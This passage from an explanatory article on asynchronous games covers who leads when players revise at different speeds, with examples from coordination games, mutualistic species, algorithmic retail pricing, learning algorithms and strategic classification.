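The role swap occurs in about 0.5% of all combinations of *m* and *f* when *r* is 11, and in no more than about 4% however large *r* becomes. The share is small because *f* must be below 2/7. Otherwise, the football fan could reasonably hope that the ballet fan would come to the football. Changing the football fan's payoffs could raise this limit, but never to 1/2, so a player with an even chance or better of being able to revise can't force a role swap in this game, however much they care.

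Libich and colleagues suggest that something like this could happen between a government and its central bank. The government is usually less flexible than the bank. But a government desperate to avoid spending cuts might force the bank to give way even if the bank were less flexible.

### Players who take turns indefinitely

Some players never face a final deadline. Two companies that use a shared technical standard, for example, earn profits every year and can switch standards from time to time. If they switch at different times, each company's current choice commits it for a while. In these asynchronous repeated games, the length of the commitment matters relative to the players' patience.

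Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, studied players who take turns and have identical payoffs. Suppose both companies earn 2 a year if they use standard A, 1 if they use standard B, and 0 if they use different ones. If they chose simultaneously every year, they could use B forever, since neither would gain by switching alone. If they take turns, patient companies always end up using A:

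1. Once both use A, neither has a reason to leave. A company could leave only to punish the other, but because their payoffs are identical, it would punish itself just as much.
2. If one company uses A, the other therefore switches to A at its next turn.
3. If both use B, a company that switches to A earns 0 for one year and 2 a year after that. This is better than 1 a year if it values next year's profit at more than half of this year's.

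Lagunoff and Matsui proved that the result holds for any number of players with identical payoffs, whether they take turns in a fixed order or get random chances to move.

This result requires the players to have identical payoffs. If they like the same outcome best but rank or value the others differently, one can punish the other without hurting itself as much. For some of these games, Lagunoff and Matsui found that the outcome depends on how patient the players are. Very impatient players can get stuck in a worse equilibrium because nobody will accept a temporary loss. Moderately patient players always reach the best outcome. Very patient players can sustain almost any outcome because threats about the distant future become strong enough.

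Ambrus and Ishii (2011), in *Asynchronous Choice in Battle of the Sexes Games*, found a similar pattern when the players disagree about which outcome is best. In their example, player 1 wants both to choose A and player 2 wants both to choose B. The players earn payoffs continuously and get separate random chances to change their choices.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
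| **Player 1 chooses A** | 4, 2 | 1, −4 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, 3 | 2, 4 |

If each insists on their own favourite, player 2 suffers much more than player 1. Suppose each player can revise once a year on average, and discounts the future so that the time before the other player's next chance to revise and the time after it count equally. If player 1 is at A, player 2 gets 2 by staying at A. If player 2 chooses B instead and player 1 switches to B at the first chance, player 2 averages (−4 + 4)/2 = 0. Ambrus and Ishii show that no other continuation would make choosing B worthwhile, so player 2 always chooses A when player 1 is at A.

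Player 1 can rely on this. If both are at B, player 1 gets 2 by staying. By switching to A, player 1 gets 1 until player 2 follows and 4 afterwards, an average of 2.5. The players therefore end up at A, wherever they start.

This result requires moderate patience. If the players can seldom revise, or care little about the future, player 1 won't accept a temporary payoff of 1 to gain 4 later. If they can revise often and care a lot about the future, player 2 can hold out without losing much. For players whose plans depend only on the other's current choice, Ambrus and Ishii's conditions guarantee A if the average number of revision chances per year is between 0.5 and 3 times the annual discount rate.

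The exact payoffs matter too. If player 2's payoff from both choosing B rose from 4 to more than 8, player 2 would still rank the outcomes the same way, but holding out at B could be worthwhile for player 2, and A would no longer be certain. For some payoffs, more than one outcome is possible however patient the players are.

Winning the contest doesn't always benefit the winner. If the players start at B in the example, player 1 expects an average of 1.83, less than the 2 from staying there forever. Player 2 knows that player 1 will switch at the first chance, so player 2 may switch first, and player 1 then gets −2 until the next chance to follow. Player 1 would be better off if both stayed at B, but can't credibly promise to stay.

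In a later article, *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, Ambrus and Ishii (2015) considered players who like the same outcome best but revise at different rates. The more the rates differ, the wider the range of payoffs for which the best outcome can be guaranteed. But without a deadline, very patient players who base their plans only on each other's current choices are certain to reach that outcome only if it is also risk dominant, the criterion that van Damme and Hurkens used to predict price leadership.

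### How much a strong preference can make up for

In all three approaches, a player in games like the venue game is stronger if they gain more from their favourite outcome, lose less when the players end up apart, gain less from giving way, and revise less often. A strong preference can therefore make up for revising more often. Ambrus and Ishii (2011) explain the effect of speed in the same way as the other models. When one player revises more often, the other is locked in for relatively longer and becomes more like a Stackelberg leader.

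The models differ in how much a stronger preference can make up for being able to revise more often. In these examples, the payoffs are the original 5, 2 and 0, except for the ballet fan's payoff from meeting at the ballet. In the game with a deadline, a ballet fan who checks twice as often as the football fan wins if that payoff is above 8. If they check ten times as often, it has to be above 32. Some payoff is high enough however often they check. If each fan has at most one chance to revise, no payoff is high enough for a ballet fan who can revise more than 2/7 of the time. In the repeated game, a stronger preference may only stop the other player from being certain to win, as it did for player 2 in Ambrus and Ishii's example.

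To predict who will lead, we need to know how often each player can revise, how strongly each prefers their favourite outcome, and whether there is a deadline. How often each can revise is often the easiest to observe. An outsider can see how often a government or central bank reviews its policy, but has to estimate how much each would sacrifice to get its way.

None of this applies to zero-sum games, where the players have opposite interests. *Zero-sum Revision Games* shows that when players in such a game can revise at random times before a deadline, it is better to be the faster player. It also shows that a small change in the payoffs or revision rates changes the expected result only slightly. In the fans' booking game, by contrast, a small change can switch the meeting place from one venue to the other.

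For example, suppose a fugitive and a pursuer wait at two equally safe bridges, in view of each other, and the fugitive escapes if they are at different bridges at nightfall. Until then, each gets random chances to switch bridges. The fugitive switches if they are at the same bridge, and the pursuer switches if they are at different ones, so whoever gets the last chance wins. If nightfall is far enough off and both get chances equally often, the fugitive escapes half the time, as if both had picked a bridge at random. If the pursuer gets chances twice as often, the fugitive escapes a third of the time, and if nine times as often, a tenth of the time. As the pursuer gets faster, the chance of escape approaches zero, the same as when the fugitive has to commit to a bridge in plain view.

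## Populations, prices and learning algorithms that adapt at different speeds

The fans who booked tickets online understood their game and planned around each other's next chance to revise. Evolving species don't plan, and some learning algorithms only adjust step by step in whichever direction currently improves their payoff. Nobody announces a commitment in these settings, but the slower side can still end up as the leader because the faster side adapts to whatever the slower side is doing.

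### The Red King effect

Biologists often expect fast evolution to be an advantage. A parasite that evolves quickly can keep infecting a host that is becoming resistant, and a host that evolves quickly can keep escaping. They call this the Red Queen effect. But in *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that in a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, the slower-evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits.

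Ants, for example, protect butterfly larvae from predators and eat the honeydew the larvae secrete. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) describes Bergstrom and Lachmann's model as a game between generous individuals, who bear the burden of cooperating, and selfish ones, who don't. The payoffs below measure reproductive success, with species 1's payoff listed first.

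| | Species 2 individual is generous | Species 2 individual is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Species 1 individual is generous** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| **Species 1 individual is selfish** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each individual meets a random member of the other species, and the type with the higher average payoff becomes more common. If a fraction *y* of the other species is generous, a generous individual averages 1.5*y* + (1 − *y*) and a selfish one averages 2*y*. Generosity therefore spreads in a species while *y* is below 2/3, and selfishness spreads while *y* is above 2/3. Eventually, one species is entirely selfish and the other entirely generous, and the selfish species gets twice the payoff.

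Suppose species 1 evolves so slowly that species 2 finishes adapting before species 1 has noticeably changed.

1. If less than two-thirds of species 1 is generous at the start, generosity spreads through the whole of species 2.
2. Species 1 now meets only generous partners, so it slowly becomes entirely selfish. It ends up with 2, and species 2 with 1.
3. If more than two-thirds of species 1 is generous at the start, species 2 becomes selfish instead, and species 1 ends up generous.

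If every starting mix is equally likely, the slow species therefore ends up as the selfish one two-thirds of the time. If it evolves at an eighth of the other species' speed, as in Gokhale and Traulsen's example, this happens about 60% of the time. If the speeds are equal, each species has an even chance.

The faster species has an advantage if both start out mostly generous, because it becomes selfish first, but a disadvantage if both start out mostly selfish, because it becomes generous first and the slower one no longer needs to. With a threshold of 2/3, four times as many starting combinations fall in the second case as in the first.

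The threshold depends on the exact payoffs. If a selfish individual got 4 instead of 2 from a generous partner, the outcomes would be ranked the same, but the threshold would fall to 2/7, and a very slow species would end up selfish only 29% of the time. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) gives Bergstrom and Lachmann's condition in terms of the payoff when both individuals are generous. If the other payoffs are as in the table, slow evolution helps when this payoff is above 1 and hurts when it is below 1.

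The speeds of evolution affect which starting points lead to each final state, but not which final states are possible. The same is true in *From friend to foe and back*, which models a relationship between hosts and their partners that can change from mutualism to antagonism or the reverse.

### When a slow species is a true leader

A Stackelberg leader in this game would always choose to be selfish and get a payoff of 2. The slow species gets 2 only if it starts out selfish enough, because evolution depends on current payoffs, not on how the other species will respond.

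A different population structure removes this dependence on the starting point. Damore and Gore (2011), in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*, consider hosts that each carry their own population of symbionts, as people carry gut bacteria. If the symbionts evolve much faster than the hosts, the long-run result is the same as in a sequential game in which the host moves first.

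With the payoffs above, a selfish host's symbionts would soon become generous, giving the host 2, while a generous host's symbionts would become selfish, giving the host 1. Selection among hosts depends on payoffs after the symbionts have responded, which are the payoffs a Stackelberg leader compares, so selfish hosts spread even if almost all hosts were generous at first.

Damore and Gore find that moving first helps a slowly evolving host in mutualisms and hurts it in antagonistic relationships. The antagonistic result fits zero-sum games, where a player who openly commits to a definite action never does better than one who follows.

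In *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, Frean and Abraham (2003) model two species playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The faster-adapting species becomes highly cooperative, while the slower one gives little in return. Frean and Abraham suggest this may explain why some microbes live inside hosts and benefit them while appearing to gain little themselves.

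### Larger groups and longer periods

Gokhale and Traulsen found that the Red King effect can reverse when more individuals interact at once. In one of their examples, each individual interacts with 19 members of the other species. One generous individual is enough to produce the benefit for the whole group, and the generous individuals share the burden of producing it. An individual then does better by being generous only if almost everyone else is selfish. The threshold therefore falls from 67% to 6.3%, so a very slow species ends up selfish only if it starts with fewer than 6.3% generous individuals.

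Even a small change in group size can give the faster species the advantage when the difference in speed is large. This happens, for example, if each individual of the fast species interacts with two individuals of the slow species instead of one, while the slow species still plays in pairs. The relevant threshold then falls to 44%.

Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, add a reward that grows with the number of cooperators. A large enough reward raises the threshold above one half and gives the slower species the advantage again. They find that a slowly evolving host can dominate when it deals with many partners, but the faster species can dominate when many individuals on each side interact, as plants and root fungi do. They cite lichens as a case where the slower species seems to dominate, and fungi that live inside grasses as a case where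 the faster species does. Their model can produce either outcome, so neither example is strong evidence for it.

Veller and colleagues model finite populations that chance mutations can eventually carry out of a settled state. They distinguish four reasons a population might evolve slowly: long generations, rare mutations, small size and weak selection, meaning that payoffs have little effect on reproduction.

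With the payoffs in the table, their results for the early stages resemble Bergstrom and Lachmann's, and weak selection gives the largest advantage. In the long run, weak selection becomes a disadvantage:

1. Suppose species 1 is selfish and species 2 is generous.
2. The easiest way out of this state is for generous mutants to take over species 1. They get 1.5 instead of 2, so selection works against them, but chance can still carry them through.
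3. This happens more easily if selection in species 1 is weak.
4. Once both species are generous, selfishness may spread in species 2 first, and species 1 then has to stay generous.

A species with weak selection therefore loses its favourable position more often. With 100 individuals in each population, raising one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 increased the ratio of time spent in the state that favours it to time spent in the other state by 35%. If the payoff for mutual generosity is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the long-run and short-run effects both reverse.

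Generation length and mutation rate make almost no difference in the long run, because a population that changes more often both enters and leaves the state that favours it more often. In populations of 50, the long run begins after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. In large populations with strong selection, it may begin so late that the species in effect stay wherever they first settled.

### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

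A slow firm can be a leader in the full sense because it can anticipate how its rivals will respond. Brown and MacKay (2023) argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that differences in pricing software make a firm's commitment to its price credible. Economists have long doubted whether a firm could keep such a commitment while a rival undercut it.

They collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without revealing which is which. The table shows when each retailer changed its prices and how much it charged for the same products.

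| Retailer | When prices change | Average price compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | |
| B | At any hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have done so but didn't. In the 72 hours after a change by D, retailer A changed the price of the same product 0.77 more times than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13%. Retailer B made 0.32 more changes, an increase of 34%. A shock that affected every retailer would probably have changed the fast retailers' prices first, but they made no extra changes before D did.

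The evidence that speed causes the price differences is weaker, because there are only five retailers and they differ in other ways. Brown and MacKay estimated shipping and distribution costs by comparing packages that differ only in the number of tablets, and concluded that these costs were not the main explanation. They acknowledge that customers may be willing to pay more at some retailers.

In their model, a slow firm sets a price for a whole period, say a week, and a fast firm can change its price during the week. When the slow firm considers a new price, it expects its rival to keep the same price at first and then switch to the best response. If customers arrive at a steady rate and the fast firm can reprice *n* times a week, the slow firm gives the first situation a weight of 1/*n* and the second a weight of 1 − 1/*n*.

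In the price duopoly from earlier, where the firms charged 56 each if they moved simultaneously, this gives the following results.

| How often the fast firm can reprice | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week, like its rival | 56.00 | 56.00 | 3,136 | 3,136 |
| Twice a week | 57.93 | 56.48 | 3,146 | 3,190 |
| Every day | 59.39 | 56.85 | 3,150 | 3,232 |
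| Continuously | 60.00 | 57.00 | 3,150 | 3,249 |

The last row is the Stackelberg outcome. The fast firm always charges less than its rival, as the fast retailers did, but both firms charge more than they would if they were equally fast. Both also earn more, so Brown and MacKay expect firms to choose different repricing frequencies when they can.

Exact payoffs don't matter here, although they did in the venue game once the players were between simultaneous play and full leadership. The fast firm has already chosen its best response when the week begins, so the slow firm earns the same profit per customer before and after the rival's first chance to reprice. Replacing profit with its logarithm therefore reduces the slow firm's marginal gains and losses by the same proportion in both parts of the week, and its best price doesn't change.

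A firm can get the same advantage without reprogramming its software often. Suppose it can change its pricing rule only once a week, but the software applies the rule every hour and takes the rival's price as an input. The firm can do no better than to use its own reaction function as the rule, so the outcome is the same as if the firm itself could reprice every hour.

If both firms use such rules, prices can rise much further. Suppose each firm's software copies the other's price, and both start at 84, the price that would maximise their joint profit. Each earns 3,528. A firm that cut its price would gain no customers from its rival, because the rival's price would fall too. Brown and MacKay show that such simple rules can support the same prices as a cartel, without the firms agreeing on anything or punishing each other for past behaviour.

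Badly chosen pricing rules can also push prices far too high. One seller of a book on Amazon once set its price at 0.9983 times a second seller's, while the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of changes raised the prices by about 27%, until the book was listed at nearly $24 million.

Brown and MacKay also fitted a model of all five retailers to their data and compared it with a market where the retailers set prices simultaneously. In the model, the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumers' gains from buying the products by 4%. These figures depend on the assumption that the retailers compete as the model describes.

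Smaller sellers can also buy fast pricing software. In a letter to the UK's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown noted that in March 2021 Repricer.com charged $249 a month for software that reacted to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly repricing. They warned that a fast algorithm may raise prices at every firm while looking competitive, because the firm that uses it charges less than its rivals.

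### Two learning algorithms with different step sizes

Many learning algorithms improve a choice by repeatedly estimating how a small change would affect their payoff, then taking a small step in the better direction. The step size determines how fast they learn. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) studies two such learners, one of which takes much smaller steps than the other.

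The quantity duopoly shows why the fast learner seems fully adjusted to the slow one. Suppose the slow firm makes 50 units, so the fast firm's best response is 35, but it currently makes 40. If the fast firm moves by a tenth of the slope of its profit at each step, the gap between its output and its best response shrinks by a fifth each time. After 20 steps, it has closed about 99% of the gap. A slow firm with a step size a hundredth as large would have changed its output by less than half a unit. The slow firm's output is therefore nearly constant while the fast firm adjusts, and the fast firm then stays close to its best response as the slow firm moves.

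Small steps alone don't make the slow firm a leader, though. If it makes *x* units and the fast firm makes *y*, the slope of its profit with *y* held fixed is 120 − 2*x* − *y*. Once the fast firm has adjusted, *y* is (120 − *x*)/2. The slope is then 60 − 1.5*x*, so the slow firm stops changing at 40 units, which is Cournot's outcome.

To become the leader, the slow firm must also account for the rival producing half a unit less for each unit the slow firm adds. That raises the slope of the slow firm's profit to 60 − *x*, so it stops at 60 units, as in Stackelberg's model. Fiez and colleagues build this correction into the leader's learning rule. The slow species in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model does not make the correction, because selection acts only on current payoffs.

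In zero-sum games, the correction makes no difference once the fast player has adjusted. At its best response, a small change in its choice has no effect on its own payoff, and therefore none on its opponent's. Learning more slowly is then enough to make a player the leader, which helps only if that player would otherwise do worse.

Fiez and colleagues require the ratio of the slow learner's steps to the fast learner's to approach zero over time. Their results are strongest for zero-sum games:

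- **Where learning can settle.** If the leader uses the correction, the only stable resting points in a zero-sum game are Stackelberg equilibria. Ordinary learning without the correction can settle at points that are neither player's best response.
- **When the follower always best-responds.** In a zero-sum game, the leader's choices converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium if they start close enough to it.
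- **When both players learn from noisy estimates.** In zero-sum games, the choices converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium with probability 1. In other games, they converge to stable points of the learning process, which need not be Stackelberg equilibria.
- **How long it takes.** If the players start near a stable Stackelberg equilibrium, they are likely to get close to it within a finite time that can be calculated, even in games that aren't zero-sum.

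These equilibria are local, meaning that the leader's choice is better than nearby alternatives, but a very different choice might be better. Replacing either player's payoff with a smoothly increasing function of it, whose slope is never zero, changes how fast the player learns but not where it can come to rest. If payoffs are averages over chance events, though, their sizes also affect where the player can come to rest.

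Fiez and colleagues tested their method on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data, such as images, and another learns to distinguish it from real data. When both networks learn in the ordinary way, they can cycle instead of settling. The leader's correction prevented this, and the networks often reached a good result at step sizes where the ordinary method cycled.

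### People who adapt to a classifier

A bank may use credit scores to decide who gets a loan, and applicants who know this may open many credit cards just to raise their scores. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. They usually assume that the decision-maker leads by publishing a rule and that people respond at once.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that which side leads depends on how often each side adapts. If a provider leaves its spam filter unchanged for months while spammers adjust their emails weekly, the spammers respond to the filter, so the provider leads. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours, the spammers lead, because they have to consider how the filter will adapt to their next emails.

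Some Uber drivers have acted as leaders, with the pricing algorithm as the follower. Researchers found that these drivers occasionally logged off together, waited for the algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

In a zero-sum contest, being the faster side never hurts the decision-maker, because a defence that changes slowly has to work even after attackers have adapted to it. But people who adapt to a bank's rule don't usually gain exactly what the bank loses, and then both sides can prefer the people to lead.

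Zrnic and colleagues' regression example shows how. Suppose a system predicts an outcome from a score. The true outcome equals a person's original score, and the scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Everyone can raise their score by up to 2 without changing their true outcome. The system multiplies the observed score by a weight *w* to get its prediction. If people raise their scores by *m*:

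- The system's loss is half the average squared error, which is [(1 − *w*)² + *w*²*m*²]/2.
- The system's best weight is 1/(1 + *m*²), so it relies on the score less when people manipulate it more.
- People's average gain is *wm*, the amount by which manipulation raises their predictions.

| Increase in scores | System's best weight | System's loss | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
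| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the system leads, people treat its weight as fixed. With any positive weight, a higher score helps them, so they raise their scores by the full 2. Given this response, the system minimizes its loss by choosing a weight of 0.2. Its loss is then 0.40, and people gain 0.40.

If the people lead, they know that the system will adapt to whatever they do. They do best by raising their scores by only 1, because any more would make the system give the score too little weight. Compared with when the system leads, the people manipulate their scores less, the system's loss falls to 0.25 and the people's gain rises to 0.50. If they could raise their scores by at most 1, they would raise them by the full 1 whoever led, and the order of play would make no difference.

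People's choice depends only on how they rank their average gains, but the system's weight depends on the exact loss function. A system that minimised its average absolute error instead of its average squared error would generally choose a different weight.

The example has two weaknesses. It doesn't let the system add or subtract a constant, which could completely undo a uniform rise in scores. It also requires the people to act as a group. One applicant's restraint has almost no effect on the system's weight, so each would do better by raising their own score by 2 while the others held back. The Uber drivers had to coordinate for the same reason.

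The first weakness is less serious in Zrnic and colleagues' other main example, where the system sorts people into two classes by logistic regression. Only people who belong in the lower class change their scores, so subtracting the same amount from everyone wouldn't undo the manipulation. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the people lead, whatever the distribution of the original scores.

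They also prove that a decision-maker can bring about either order of play by choosing how often to update:

- **Slower than the people.** The decision-maker tries a slightly altered rule, waits for people to adapt, measures the loss, and uses it to choose the next rule. Because it measures its loss after the response, it doesn't need to know people's payoffs to become the leader. Under certain conditions, the guaranteed limit on its average excess loss halves with every sixteenfold increase in the number of rounds.
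- **Faster than the people.** The decision-maker retrains its rule until it is nearly the best response to people's current behaviour, and only then do they change again. If the people learn well enough that their average loss approaches that of their best fixed choice, play approaches the equilibrium in which they lead.

Zrnic and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 100 artificial data points. The slower side updated 50,000 times, and the faster side updated 200 times for each of those. When people could change their scores by up to 2, and 10% or 50% of them belonged in the higher class, both sides clearly did better if the people led. When 90% belonged in the higher class, or when people could change their scores by only 1, both orders of play gave the same result in the long run. Even then, both sides generally did better during the simulation if the people led.

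In a second set of simulations, people could change their scores as much as they liked, but larger changes carried a larger penalty. Both sides again did better when the people led and the decision-maker followed. The difference shrank as the penalty for a given change increased, and it vanished when the penalty was very high and 90% of people belonged in the higher class. All these simulations used artificial data, so they confirm the theory's predictions within the model but are not evidence of how real applicants behave.

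Both sides agree about who should lead in these examples, but they may disagree in other settings. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the people's speed is fixed. If people could also choose their speed, and both sides wanted to lead, each might slow its updates to become the leader. Zrnic and colleagues suggest that this could prevent the two sides from interacting at all.
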